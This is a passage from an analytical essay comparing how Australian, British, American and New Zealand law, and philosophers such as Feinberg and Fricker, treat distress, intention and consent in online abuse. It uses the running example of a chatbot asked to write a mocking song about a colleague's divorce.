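Another of the Commissioner's experts, Timothy Graham, conceded that nobody could determine the poster's intent from the content of the post or any other data on the platform. That is a fair description of Elston's post, which was consistent with both malice and political campaigning, but it is too strong as a general rule because some people say what they are trying to do.

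The tribunal's reasoning has weak points. O'Donovan wrote that the post could do harm only if Cook read it, but section 7 also covers harm that reaches the target indirectly, through other people seeing the material. A poster might well expect a target's friends to pass on what they had seen. Elston also posted about Cook another 31 times after X blocked the original. The tribunal held that later events can help show intention, but it did not explain why these posts made no difference. Perhaps by then Elston was campaigning against the notice, but the tribunal did not address this in its reasons.

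Appeals from the tribunal go to the Federal Court on questions of law only, and there appears to be no appeal judgment in this case.

If a guest at the staff party posted a video of the divorce song and the colleague were an Australian adult, the offence limb would probably be easy to satisfy unless the colleague had agreed to the song. The intention limb would depend on facts outside the video, such as whether the guest tagged the colleague, knew the colleague was close to breaking down, or had told a friend that the aim was to cause a breakdown. If the guest meant the song as a friendly gesture, the regulator could not have the video removed, even if the colleague was unable to work for a month afterwards. A guest who wanted laughs and did not care about the colleague would be in much the same position as Elston.

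### The 2026 amendments

Delia Rickard's independent review of the Act had recommended a lower threshold. The ordinary person would only have to conclude that the poster likely intended some effect on a particular adult, and regard the material as menacing, harassing or seriously offensive. Almost anyone who posts a song about a colleague intends some effect on that colleague, so the argument about the video would shift to how offensive it was.

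The Australian Government's *Government Response to the Independent Review of the Online Safety Act 2021* (2026) "noted" this proposal without adopting it, and warned that a wider scheme would probably be burdensome to operate and counterproductive. Rickard had also wanted the regulator to consider the cumulative harm caused by online hate. The government replied that such harm was an "inherently subjective concept" that would be hard to define. Senator Fatima Payman had meanwhile introduced a private bill, the *Online Safety Amendment (Broadening Adult Cyber Abuse Protections) Bill 2026* (Parliament of Australia, 2026), to lower the threshold.

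Parliament passed the Government's own amendments in November, as So (2026) reported in *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*. The September draft, the Parliament of Australia's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), left section 7 and the definition of serious harm alone. What it changed was the procedure:

- The regulator could act 24 hours after the target complained to the platform, instead of 48.
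- It could waive that complaint if the platform had no working complaints system, or if complaining would risk further harm.
- It could order the removal of reposted material without a fresh complaint to the platform, within six months of the first notice.
- It could order search engines to stop linking to material that was already subject to a removal notice.

The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee (2026), in its report *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026*, lists removal notices for adult cyber-abuse and link-deletion notices among the key provisions, but does not list a new definition of adult cyber-abuse. The *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Act 2026* therefore seems to have sped up removal without expanding the range of posts that can be removed.

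According to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*, the Act now also lets the Commissioner order the removal or blocking of any app or website whose main purpose or use is making fake nude images. The Commissioner must establish what the service is mainly designed or used for, but need not consider how anyone in the images felt.

Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms* reports that the new duty of care applies to providers of AI chatbots, who must take responsibility for protecting users from seriously harmful material and conduct. In the September draft by the Parliament of Australia, that category included material "intended to cause serious harm by menacing or harassing an individual". Unlike section 7, this clause did not mention an ordinary reasonable person. A chatbot's provider would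 therefore have to decide for itself what a user intended, and the request for the divorce song would count only if something in the conversation showed that the user intended serious harm.

### Harassment in British and American discrimination law

Section 26 of the UK's *Equality Act 2010* makes the affected person's own view a formal part of the test. It covers unwanted conduct related to a protected characteristic, such as sex, race, age or disability. The claimant must also prove that the conduct had either the purpose or the effect of violating their dignity, or of creating an intimidating, hostile, degrading, humiliating or offensive environment for them.

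When a claimant relies on the effect of the conduct, the tribunal must take into account the claimant's perception, the other circumstances of the case, and whether it is reasonable for the conduct to have that effect. Lord Justice Underhill explained in *Pemberton v Inwood* (2018) that the claim should fail if the claimant did not perceive the conduct as having that effect, or if the claimant did but this was not reasonable.

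The divorce song might not relate to a protected characteristic, because divorce is not one. Lyrics that mock the colleague as a middle-aged woman whom nobody will want again may relate to her age and sex, but lyrics about who kept the dog probably relate to neither. If the song does relate to a protected characteristic, a colleague who enjoyed it still has no claim based on its effect. A colleague whom it humiliated has a claim if that reaction was reasonable. The singer's good intentions do not rule out the claim, but the tribunal can weigh them among the circumstances.

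American law on hostile workplaces also combines a subjective element with an objective one. In *Harris v Forklift Systems* (1993), the president of an equipment-rental company repeatedly insulted a manager, Teresa Harris, for being a woman, and made sexual suggestions to her in front of other staff. The trial court agreed that this would offend a reasonable woman, but dismissed the claim because it did not consider the conduct severe enough to be expected to seriously affect Harris's psychological well-being.

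The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that both the employee and a reasonable person must find the working environment hostile or abusive. Psychological injury is relevant but not essential, because the law applies "before the harassing conduct leads to a nervous breakdown". Courts should consider how often the conduct occurred, how severe it was, whether it was threatening or humiliating, and whether it interfered with the employee's work.

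O'Connor's threshold for the employee's own reaction is lower than New Zealand's requirement of serious emotional distress. An employee can win by showing that the workplace had become abusive, even if she did not become ill and could still function. But the law O'Connor was applying, Title VII of the *Civil Rights Act 1964*, covers only discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The divorce song would have to be connected with one of these, and a single song would rarely be severe enough. The same song after a year of similar jokes from the same manager would make a much stronger case.

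### Recklessness in Counterman v Colorado

For several years Billy Counterman sent Facebook messages to a singer in Colorado whom he had never met. When she blocked him, he opened new accounts. Some messages suggested that he was watching her, and others told her to die. She became anxious, slept badly and cancelled performances.

Colorado prosecuted him under a stalking law with a distress standard much like New Zealand's. The law applied only if his messages would cause a reasonable person serious emotional distress and did cause the singer such distress. The Supreme Court did not have to rule on her distress. The prosecution relied on his words being "true threats", serious expressions of an intent to commit violence, which the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech does not protect. The Colorado courts had decided whether they were threats by considering how a reasonable person would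 understand them.

The Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that the state also had to prove that Counterman was at least reckless, meaning he knew others could regard his messages as threatening violence and sent them anyway. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that under a purely objective rule, people would avoid saying lawful things for fear of misjudging how others might take them. The Court chose recklessness as a compromise, because requiring intent would have let more people escape punishment for frightening others.

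Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, thought that the objective test already protected speakers, because the reasonable person takes context into account. She warned that the new rule would favour speakers who are deluded about how they sound, who deny knowing it as a tactic, or who happen to leave no evidence that they knew. The objection is strong in stalking cases, where the sender's delusion may be part of what frightens the recipient.

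Recklessness lies between the intention that section 7 requires and the indifference that saved Elston. A person who knows that a message may terrify its recipient and sends it anyway is reckless, even if they do not want to cause terror. But *Counterman* concerns awareness of a threat of violence and does not make recklessness about distress a crime. The divorce song contains no threat, so a prosecutor could not use the decision to punish it, however upset the colleague is. If a verse joked about burning down the colleague's new flat, a court would have to decide whether it was a serious threat and whether the singer knew that people might take it as one.

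### What the words can settle

The table separates what a decision-maker could learn from the lyrics from what would have to come from elsewhere.

| Test | From the text alone | Facts about the affected person | Facts about the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 7, intention limb | How hostile the words are, and any stated purpose | Vulnerabilities the speaker knew of | Motive, habits, history with the target, attempts to reach them |
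| Section 7, offence limb | How insulting or menacing the words are | Their position, and whether they agreed | Any history that makes the words menacing |
| Equality Act, section 26 | Whether the words mention a protected characteristic, and how degrading they are | Whether the conduct was unwanted, and how they perceived it | Purpose, if the claimant relies on it |
| *Harris* | Whether the words are sexist, racist or similar | How they perceived the workplace, and the effect on their work | Rank, and how often the conduct occurred |
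| *Counterman* | Whether the words could be a threat of violence | Their relationship to the speaker, which affects how a reasonable person reads the words | Whether the speaker was aware of the risk |

The offence limb of section 7 comes closest to a judgement about text. Once a decision-maker knows that the target is a transgender man, or is in the middle of a divorce, they can compare the words with that position without meeting the person, so this is the part that a language model simulating a reasonable person has the best chance of applying. But someone still has to decide how much of the target's situation to include. The song may seem tasteless if the ordinary person in the colleague's position is merely divorcing, but it looks like harassment if they have also begged the office never to mention the divorce.

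The official and the tribunal both applied the judgement of an ordinary reasonable person to the same sentences about Cook. They reached opposite conclusions about Elston's intention, largely because the official had little more than the post, the article and the complaint, while the tribunal heard five days of evidence.

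## Laws that turn on consent or intention instead of distress

In 2022 the British government asked Parliament to create a general offence of sending seriously distressing messages, but withdrew the proposal later that year. In 2023 Parliament made consent the main test in the law on sharing intimate images, which had previously required an intention to cause distress. New Zealand had made a similar change in 2022, and in 2025 the United States passed a federal law that includes tests of both consent and harm.

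### A British offence based on serious distress

Two older offences covered many abusive messages in England and Wales. Section 127(1) of the *Communications Act 2003* prohibits sending a message over a public network if it is "grossly offensive", indecent, obscene or menacing. The House of Lords held in *DPP v Collins* (2006) that the sender commits the offence by sending the message, whether or not anyone receives it or is upset by it. Section 1 of the *Malicious Communications Act 1988* applies to indecent or grossly offensive messages if one of the sender's purposes is to cause distress or anxiety.

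The Law Commission's *Modernising Communications Offences* recommended replacing both offences in July 2021. The Commission, an independent body that advises on the law of England and Wales, objected that words like "indecent" do not reliably identify harm. Sexual messages between consenting adults may be indecent without hurting anyone. In the *Chambers* case, prosecutors charged a man who had joked on Twitter about blowing an airport "sky high". But the offences could miss a message that was harmful only because of its context, such as one that deliberately exploited the recipient's vulnerabilities.

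Under the proposed offence, prosecutors would have had to prove that a message was likely to cause at least serious distress to someone likely to encounter it, that the sender intended to cause such distress, and that the sender had no reasonable excuse. Courts would have had to consider the context, including the characteristics of the likely audience, and whether the message was meant as a contribution to a matter of public interest. The maximum sentence was two years.

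The Commission called psychological harm the "common denominator" of online abuse and cited research in which 94.1% of people reported distress as a reaction to cyber-harassment. This supports only part of the case for a distress standard, because acceptable messages such as redundancy notices and bad reviews also distress people, and a survey about harassment doesn't measure how many such messages do.

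The Law Commission meant the word "serious" to exclude much of this by requiring "a big, sizeable harm" and not merely one that was "more than trivial". The Commission's *Reforms to protect victims of online abuse and safeguard freedom of expression* (2021) added that criminal courts already knew the threshold from the *Protection from Harassment Act 1997*.

Unlike New Zealand's Parliament, the Commission did not require proof that anyone had suffered. It reasoned that a victim's suffering did not show how culpable the sender was, and left judges to consider that suffering at sentencing. This reasoning slightly overstates the point, because a victim's reaction can be evidence of what the sender expected. But the approach would have helped a complainant like the woman in *Police v B*, where the prosecution could not prove that her distress was serious.

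The Commission had first proposed to punish senders who were merely aware of a risk of harm. After receiving 124 written responses, it decided to require intention, to protect freedom of expression. If a guest posted a video of the divorce song, the colleague could be part of the likely audience without following the guest's account, if a mutual friend was likely to show them the video. But a guest who did not know how badly the colleague was coping would be hard to convict, because prosecutors would struggle to prove that the guest intended serious distress.

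### Why ministers withdrew it

The government accepted the proposal in early 2022 and added it to the Online Safety Bill to replace section 1 of the 1988 Act and most of section 127. The Law Commission welcomed this because grossly offensive messages would no longer be criminal "regardless of whether harm was likely or intended".

The Bill also required platforms to deal with illegal content, so moderators would have had to judge whether a post was likely to cause serious distress and whether its author intended that. In an analysis on the media-law blog Inforrm, the lawyer Graham Smith reported that a parliamentary committee supported the offence but acknowledged witnesses' uncertainty about how platforms would identify such posts. A second committee thought the public-interest requirement could address concerns about ambiguity.

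Smith criticised the platform duties, arguing that the law imposes safety duties for harm that can be objectively established, such as physical injury, but is reluctant to do so for distress from speech. He cited *Rhodes* (2015), in which the pianist James Rhodes's former wife tried to stop him publishing a memoir about being sexually abused as a child, because she feared its effect on their son. The Supreme Court ruled for Rhodes, holding that no general law prohibits publishing facts that cause distress, "even if that is the person's intention". Under the proposed offence, someone who posted a true account of abuse partly to hurt the abuser might have met the intention requirement, and would then have depended on a court's view of what counts as a reasonable excuse.

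Kemi Badenoch objected more bluntly in July 2022, while standing for the Conservative leadership: "We should not be legislating for hurt feelings." Toby Young, founder of the Free Speech Union, quoted her with approval that November, when ministers dropped the offence. He also pointed out a drawback of dropping it, since ministers had meant it to replace older offences that he considered worse.

The UK government's *New protections for children and free speech added to internet laws* announced the offence's withdrawal on 28 November and reported fears that it would criminalise legitimate speech "on the basis that it has caused someone offence". In *2022 Statement on the Online Safety Bill*, the minister responsible, Michelle Donelan (2022), told the Commons that the offence could have criminalised "legitimate discussion of some topics", but gave no example.

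"Hurt feelings" was an unfair description of the draft, because the offence did not cover messages that were merely offensive, or messages whose senders did not intend serious distress. The concern about legitimate discussion is more persuasive. A police officer or moderator often has little evidence beyond the words, and may infer both the intention and the likely distress from how offensive the words are. An Australian official reasoned in much this way about Christopher Elston's post, and a tribunal with more evidence disagreed.

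### The offences that remained

Ministers kept the older offences when they withdrew the new one, so a person can still commit a crime by sending a message that was neither intended nor likely to cause serious distress.

| Offence | Harm the sender must intend | Harm that must be likely or occur | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful communications, as proposed | Serious distress | Serious distress must be likely | Never enacted |
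| *Communications Act*, section 127(1) | None | None | In force |
| *Malicious Communications Act*, section 1 | Distress or anxiety | None | In force for indecent or grossly offensive messages |
| *Online Safety Act*, section 179 (false communications) | "Non-trivial" psychological or physical harm | None | In force since January 2024 |

A guest who posted the divorce song could in principle be guilty under section 127(1) even if the colleague loved it, as long as a court found the lyrics grossly offensive.

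Big Brother Watch's *Campaigners urge Burnham to review UK’s “anti free speech laws”* (2026) reports that police arrested more than 62,000 people for communications offences over five years, and that courts convicted 12,292. Cumbria's force made arrests at about 14 times the rate of neighbouring Northumbria's. The civil-liberties group, which wants these laws reviewed, blames their vague wording. Vague wording could explain the difference, but police forces may also have different priorities, and the totals do not show how many of the people arrested had threatened or harassed someone.

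Parliament kept the false communications offence in section 179 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*. A person commits it if, without a reasonable excuse, they send a message they know to be false, intending it to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to people likely to encounter it. Recognised news publishers are exempt.

Parliament did not define "non-trivial". The Law Commission, which had recommended the phrase, wanted it to include distress and anxiety but exclude annoyance and inconvenience. It considered this a higher threshold than the old law's "annoyance, inconvenience or needless anxiety". The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) thought the new offence covered a wider range of intended harm. Both may be right, since the phrase excludes mere annoyance but adds physical harm.

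The threshold is still well below serious distress, but it is easier to defend here because the prosecutor must also prove that the sender knew the message was false, which does not depend on anyone's feelings. If the song invented an affair, a guest who posted the video could commit the offence if they knew the affair never happened and intended to hurt the colleague. Someone who only sang the verse live at the party could not, because the offence covers only electronic communications, letters and other objects.

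The Act's offence of sending someone a picture of genitals also refers to distress. The sender must either intend to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or be seeking sexual gratification and reckless about causing them. None of the Act's new communications offences requires a court to find that anyone actually suffered.

### Intimate images

In the statement withdrawing the harmful communications offence, Donelan also promised to criminalise sharing intimate images without consent. Under the *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015*, prosecutors had to prove that the person who shared a private sexual photograph intended to distress the person shown. Proving that distress was the natural and probable result was not enough. A man who posted such photographs of his former partner to impress his friends could therefore escape conviction, however distressed she was.

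The *Online Safety Act 2023* repealed that offence. Prosecutors must now prove that the defendant intentionally shared the image, that the person shown did not consent, and that the defendant did not reasonably believe they had consented. To decide whether the belief was reasonable, a court considers any steps the defendant took to find out whether the person consented. The law applies to an image that "appears to show" someone, so it includes convincing fakes.

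An intention to cause alarm, distress or humiliation raises the maximum sentence from six months to two years. A court that is not sure of that intention can still convict the defendant of the basic offence. The law used to require an intention to cause distress for there to be a crime, but that intention now mainly affects how serious the crime is.

Parliament has since applied the consent test to earlier stages. Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions regarding intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act* reports that creating a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or requesting one, became an offence on 6 February 2026. A user may therefore commit an offence by typing a request to a chatbot. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds offences of taking an intimate photograph without consent and of copying one that the subject shared only for temporary viewing. These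 offences were not yet in force in late July 2026.

The same Act requires platforms to have systems for removing intimate images within 48 hours of a report. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) explains that the report must come from the person shown or someone acting for them. It must identify the content, give contact details, and declare that sharing the image amounts to an offence. The report does not have to describe any distress. A platform need not act if it concludes that the content falls outside the definition or that the report came from someone else.

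In 2022, New Zealand's Parliament added section 22A to the *Harmful Digital Communications Act*. The section makes it an offence to post an intimate visual recording without reasonable excuse, knowing that the subject has not consented or being reckless about whether they have. The maximum penalty is the same as for the older offence in section 22, but the prosecution does not have to prove intended, likely or actual distress. If section 22A had existed at the time of *Police v B*, the case would probably have depended on whether the woman had agreed to her husband posting the photographs, and the court would not have had to decide how upset she was.

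Under the US *Take It Down Act*, which became law in May 2025, prosecutors in cases involving images of adults must prove that publication was intended to cause harm or did cause it, including "psychological, financial, or reputational harm". They must also prove that a fake image was published without consent, or that the subject of a real image had a reasonable expectation of privacy when it was made. The offence excludes matters of public concern. Someone who posts a real intimate photograph of an adult as a joke, intending no harm and causing none, does not commit this federal offence but could commit the basic English one.

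The American removal duty does not depend on harm. Since 19 May 2026, platforms covered by the Act have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown or their representative. The request must be signed and include a statement of good-faith belief that the person did not consent to publication. Removal reasonably requires less evidence than a prison sentence, and a platform could hardly investigate someone's distress in two days. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, warned that the short deadline would lead platforms to delete lawful material without checking it properly. The Act has no procedure for the poster to contest a request.

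### What a consent rule can and cannot do

Lack of consent is usually easier to prove than distress. The person in the image can testify that they never agreed, without describing panic attacks or producing medical records. A consent-based law also protects people who do not yet know about the image, and those who were angry about it but not seriously distressed.

Consent can also be established in advance. Someone who wants to post a photograph can ask the person in it, and if they get no answer, they know they do not have permission. Asking whether the post would seriously distress that person is less reliable, because people can misjudge their own reactions. A chatbot has only the user's word on either question, but a consent rule gives it a clear default of refusing unless there is good reason to believe the colleague agreed.

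Such a rule does not cover all real distress. In England, a person who once consented to an image being shared publicly generally has no protection under this offence when it is shared again, even if they now find it unbearable to see.

The larger difficulty is that people often have good reasons to publish things their subjects would never agree to. Such reasons are uncommon with intimate images, but the English and New Zealand laws still allow for a reasonable excuse. In 2021 a California judge dismissed former congresswoman Katie Hill's claim against the Daily Mail for publishing intimate photographs of her, because the judge considered them relevant to her fitness for office.

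People often have such reasons to speak or write about someone without consent. A restaurant critic does not need the chef's permission, and the man in *Keller v Peters* is very unlikely to have agreed to an article about women's complaints against him. Under a general consent rule, anyone could veto criticism, satire or reporting about themselves. The rule might work for the divorce song, since the colleague is a private person whom somebody could ask. But it would be a bad rule for a song about a prime minister's divorce, even though the two requests might differ only in the name.

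The British government is now considering abuse that falls between these cases. On 2 December 2026 the Ministry of Justice's *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse* (2026) opened an eight-week inquiry into images used to degrade or humiliate women and girls, whether or not the images are intimate. For example, someone might take an ordinary photograph from a woman's social media account and repost it with sexualised or degrading comments. She may have published the photograph herself, and the harm comes largely from the comments. If Parliament required consent for every repost, it would also restrict news reporting and satire. If it prohibited "degrading" comments, courts would have to define another category like "grossly offensive". If it required serious distress, it would return to the test that ministers abandoned in 2022.

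## Philosophical arguments about whose judgement of harm should count

Legislators who mention distress in a law may regard it as a sign that somebody has suffered harm, or as the harm itself. People who argue about cruel messages often switch between these ideas, but the difference matters to anyone who cannot find out how the affected person felt.

### Distress as evidence and as a constituent

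A broken wrist usually hurts, so pain is good evidence of a fracture. But a doctor can also detect the fracture with an X-ray, and it is there even if the patient feels nothing. A headache cannot exist without pain, because pain is part of what makes it a headache.

Suppose that after the party the colleague's staff stop taking them seriously. The colleague's misery is evidence that they have lost standing, but an observer could also establish this from how the staff behave in meetings. If the misery is itself the harm, the staff's behaviour matters only as evidence of misery. An observer who later learned that the colleague had never minded would have to conclude that the song did no harm.

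Other evidence can take the place of distress when distress is only evidence of harm. In *Harris*, for example, psychological injury was only evidence that a workplace was abusive. When distress is part of the harm itself, other facts can help an observer estimate it but cannot replace it. New Zealand's section 22 makes distress part of the offence, so the court discharged the man whose texts about killing had only angered his former partner.

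The philosopher Joel Feinberg drew a related distinction in *Offense to Others* (1985), a liberal argument for letting the law restrict some offensive conduct. He defined harm as a wrongful setback to someone's interests, and offence as a disliked mental state such as disgust, shock or embarrassment. Simpson's *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense* (2018) quotes the philosopher Douglas Husak's remark that "we can be harmed without our knowledge", whereas nobody can be offended without feeling it.

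Some distress is harmful in its own right. Keating (2024), in *When Is Emotional Distress Harm?*, takes the idea that physical harm is an impairment of normal physical capacities and extends it to emotional injuries. On this account, distress is harm when it leaves someone with impaired psychological capacities. Nicola Pere's panic attacks and sleeplessness would probably qualify, but an evening of embarrassment would not.

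A chatbot can therefore assess some harms without predicting anyone's feelings. If the lyrics invent an affair or reveal that the colleague is in treatment for alcoholism, the chatbot can foresee damage to the colleague's reputation or privacy from the words and a few facts. If the only likely harm is distress, the chatbot has to predict the distress.

### The affected person's authority

People know their own feelings in a way that nobody else does, which philosophers call first-person authority. A colleague who feels humiliated by a song knows this without having to observe their own face or behaviour. Defenders of first-person authority conclude that a stranger who calls the song harmless is claiming to know something that only the colleague can report.

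In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, the philosopher Adrian Piper defends a moral version of this view. In one example, a woman called Washington is hurt by a man's intrusive remarks, and an acquaintance suggests that she tends to see slights where none were intended. Piper accepts that other moral considerations may outweigh Washington's pain, but holds that they do not entitle anyone to ignore or belittle it.

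Defenders of first-person authority sometimes want it to cover more than it does. People are the best judges of whether they feel humiliated, though they can lie about it. They have no special knowledge of what someone else intended, or of whether their own feelings meet a legal threshold such as "serious".

An American court has given individuals a similar authority in law. Farella Braun + Martel's *Ninth Circuit Finds Female Employee's Unwelcome Advances On Male Colleague Potentially Actionable* describes a man who complained of sexual advances from a woman at work. He admitted that most men would have welcomed them, but they embarrassed him, partly because of his Christian background. The trial court ruled against him, but the appeal court reversed the ruling because whether advances are welcome depends on the individual's circumstances and feelings, provided that he communicates them.

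That proviso is a problem for a chatbot because the colleague has told it nothing. A friend, an annotator or a model that imagines the colleague's reaction does not have the colleague's first-person authority, so a chatbot that refuses because the colleague would probably be hurt is relying on its own judgement. It can still give weight to anything the colleague has said. If the user mentions that the colleague begged the office never to bring up the divorce, that is second-hand testimony, and it deserves more weight than the user's impression that the colleague will be amused.

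### Testimonial injustice

A person can be the authority on their own feelings and still not be believed. In *Testimonial Injustice*, Fricker (2007) describes the wrong done when a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice. In the central case, the prejudice concerns the speaker's social identity, such as their race or sex, and also exposes them to other kinds of injustice.

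Fricker's main example is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson, a black man in 1930s Alabama, is accused of raping a white woman. The evidence shows her attacker led with his left fist, and Robinson's left arm is disabled, but the white jurors cannot bring themselves to believe him. In a milder example, from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*, a man dismisses Marge Sherwood's correct suspicion of murder as "female intuition". In both cases the hearers miss the truth and wrong the speaker as someone capable of knowing things. A manager who tells a woman she is being oversensitive about a joke may do the same on a smaller scale.

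Fricker's rule is that hearers must give a speaker as much credibility as the evidence of their truthfulness supports, though some people take this argument as a reason to believe every complainant. An honest mistake is not a testimonial injustice in her sense. Judge Doherty may have set too high a standard when he twice dismissed the charge in *Police v B*, but that alone does not show that he was prejudiced against the complainant.

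A platform that receives the colleague's complaint about a video can apply Fricker's rule directly. A chatbot asked for the lyrics has no testimony from the colleague to disbelieve, so the closest risk is that it believes the user too readily. Fricker does not usually count excess credibility as an injustice, because believing one person more need not mean believing another less. But she describes Robinson's trial as a zero-sum contest, and the user's and colleague's views of the song can conflict in the same way. If the user says the colleague will love the song and the colleague would say the opposite, unearned trust in the user makes the chatbot more likely to write something the colleague would have objected to.

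### The reasonable woman

Some feminist lawyers also argued that the law's "reasonable person" had always been a man. *The Reasonable Woman Standard* traces the "reasonable woman" alternative to Judge Damon Keith's 1986 dissent in a sexual-harassment case. A Ninth Circuit panel adopted it by two votes to one in *Ellison v. Brady* (1991).

Kerry Ellison worked for the US tax authority in California, where Sterling Gray, a colleague she barely knew, sat twenty feet away. He pestered her with questions, asked her out, and handed her a note saying he had cried over her. When she left for a training course, he mailed her a three-page letter about "watching" and "experiencing" her from far away. She was frightened and asked her supervisor to transfer one of them. The trial court called Gray's conduct "isolated and genuinely trivial" and dismissed her claim.

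Judge Robert Beezer, writing for the majority, accepted that Gray might have seen himself as a harmless romantic. But women are far more often victims of sexual assault, so a woman who receives such a letter may reasonably fear violence, while a man may not see the threat. Beezer thought that a "sex-blind" standard tended to be male-biased and would let harassers continue whenever their behaviour was common. The majority held that a woman has a case if a reasonable woman would find the conduct severe or pervasive enough to create an abusive workplace, even if the harasser did not realise it. Ellison could therefore take her claim to trial.

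Beezer adopted a reasonable woman standard, rather than relying on Ellison's own judgement, to protect employers from the concerns of "the rare hyper-sensitive employee". The standard therefore rests on what members of a group have reason to fear rather than on first-person authority, so a woman whose reaction was sincere but very unusual would lose her case.

Judge Albert Stephens also wanted a trial but dissented from the new "reasonable woman" standard. He objected that the majority had no evidence for its view of how men and women differ, and that men can understand how conduct affects women. He also asked what a court should do if a man and a woman complained about the same workplace. Some feminists thought the standard didn't go far enough, because judges would still decide which women were reasonable. Two years later, in *Harris*, the Supreme Court referred to a "reasonable person".

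Someone who cannot ask the affected person can still apply a reasonable-woman standard, because it requires knowledge of a group's circumstances, not of one person's mind. But they may substitute a stereotype for that knowledge. Beezer's reasoning is persuasive because he identified a specific fact, the risk of assault, that explained why the letter was frightening. The equivalent facts about the song are that the colleague is going through a divorce and must face some of the audience on Monday. A chatbot that knew only the colleague's sex could infer very little about how the song would be received.

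### Notice, sensitivity and silencing

The first objection to relying on the affected person's judgement is that people need to know what a law forbids before they act. Under a pure distress standard, a speaker may not know whether a message was lawful until the recipient reacts. Judge Stephens made a similar point in *Ellison*, writing that an employee's particular sensibilities are not part of the workplace until they become obvious. The Ninth Circuit majority replied that the discrimination statute targets the effects of conduct rather than fault, and that employers can train their staff. That reply is reasonable when the remedy is against an employer, but poor when the speaker could go to prison.

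This objection is much weaker against a chatbot's refusal. A user who is refused a song has not broken any law and can ask for a different one. But they have an interest in knowing why, since one more fact about the colleague might change the answer.

A second objection is that the most easily hurt person would set the rule for everybody. In *Rethinking the Offense Principle*, Simester and von Hirsch (2002) argue that an objection requires a reason beyond the fact that someone is upset. They imagine a man who objects to another man's garish orange tie. If they are strangers, his dislike gives the wearer no duty to change, but he has a fair complaint if it is his birthday party and the wearer knows how much he hates that colour.

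The example suggests that unusual sensitivity matters more when the speaker knows about it. A user who doesn't know that the colleague finds the divorce unbearable may deserve some leniency, but a user who tells the chatbot about that distress does not.

The third objection is that people can use reports of distress to silence others. The man in *Keller v Peters* may well have been distressed, but that was a poor reason to stop an article about women's complaints against him. The Australian tribunal had the same danger in mind when it warned against censorship based on emotional responses.

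McTernan (2024), who defends taking offence, accepts part of this objection. In *On Giving and Taking Offence*, she treats offence as a response to an affront to one's social standing rather than merely a character flaw. But she conceded in an interview with the Prindle Institute that offence can also reinforce hierarchy, as when a self-important professor takes ordinary treatment as a slight. Simpson conjectures that legal restrictions on offensive conduct may encourage people to take offence more often, though this would be hard to test.

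A chatbot that refuses whenever it predicts distress could protect the professor even if he never complained. It would also shield politicians from satire, as a general consent rule would. Predicted distress is therefore a weaker reason to refuse a song when its subject has power over the singer.

### Feinberg's balancing test

Feinberg thought that preventing serious offence was always a good reason for a criminal prohibition, though other reasons could outweigh it. He introduced the problem with stories, reproduced in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Liberalism, Toleration, and Freedom of Speech* (2023), about an imaginary bus ride among passengers who do increasingly repellent things, such as smashing a corpse's face with a hammer. No one is injured, but the other passengers cannot easily look away. Feinberg compared such conduct to a nuisance like a constant piercing noise, which interferes with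 other people's freedom by taking over their attention.

He weighed the seriousness of the offence against the reasonableness of the conduct. Under the discount for abnormal susceptibility, a reaction counts for less if it arises from unusual sensitivity. Brubaker's 1986 review of the book lists most of the other factors in the table, which applies them to the divorce song.

| Factor | Side of the balance | The divorce song |
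|---|---|---|
| Intensity and duration of the offence | Seriousness | Depends on the colleague |
| Extent: how generally people would react this way | Seriousness | A reader can estimate it from the lyrics and the setting |
| How easily the person can avoid it | Seriousness | Not easily, since leaving would draw attention |
| Whether the person consented to the risk | Seriousness | The chatbot has only the user's word |
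| Abnormal susceptibility | Seriousness, as a discount | Unknown unless the user mentions it |
| Importance to the speaker and value to society | Reasonableness | Usually small, though greater for political satire |
| Other times, places or ways to do it | Reasonableness | Plenty, including showing the colleague the lyrics first |
| Spite or malice | Reasonableness | Sometimes evident from the request |
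| Nature of the place | Reasonableness | A work party, where rude jokes may be normal |

A chatbot could assess much of this without information about the colleague's state of mind. The colleague would be trapped in the room, the song had little value beyond a laugh, and the user could easily choose another subject. Feinberg was writing about criminal law, where he wanted a strong case before conduct was prohibited. A company deciding which songs its model will write can reasonably refuse on a weaker case.

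Feinberg did not require the offended people to have good reasons for their reaction. Simester and von Hirsch object that if enough people became sufficiently irritated by beggars, his test could justify a ban on begging. *Harm and Offense Today* (2024) shows that this worry has a basis in practice, citing American decisions that upheld bans on women baring their breasts in public, including one that relied on "protecting public sensibilities". Simester and von Hirsch would allow the state to punish offensive conduct only if it also wrongs someone. This requirement would not rule out punishing a cruel song, because they regard intentionally demeaning treatment as a wrong.

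Discounting unusual susceptibility can leave a person unprotected even from someone who knows about it. In *Rogers v. Elliott* (1888), a Massachusetts man suffering from sunstroke had convulsions when the bell of a nearby church rang. The priest knew this and refused to stop, but the man lost because the court judged the noise by its effect on ordinary people. The whole town perhaps needed the bell, whereas hardly anyone needs a song about a colleague's divorce. Feinberg's test can reflect this difference, since a singer who picks the subject because the colleague is fragile acts from spite.

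An unusual reaction may also be reasonable. In 1977 the leader of an American Nazi party planned an assembly in Skokie, Illinois, because many Holocaust survivors lived there. *Taking profound offence seriously* (Cohen-Almagor, 2020) cites psychological studies that found survivors extremely vulnerable to reminders of what the Nazis had done to them. Most Americans would not have reacted as strongly, but that is no reason to discount the survivors' pain. A decision-maker should therefore discount a reaction only if it is both unusual and hard to explain by the person's experiences.

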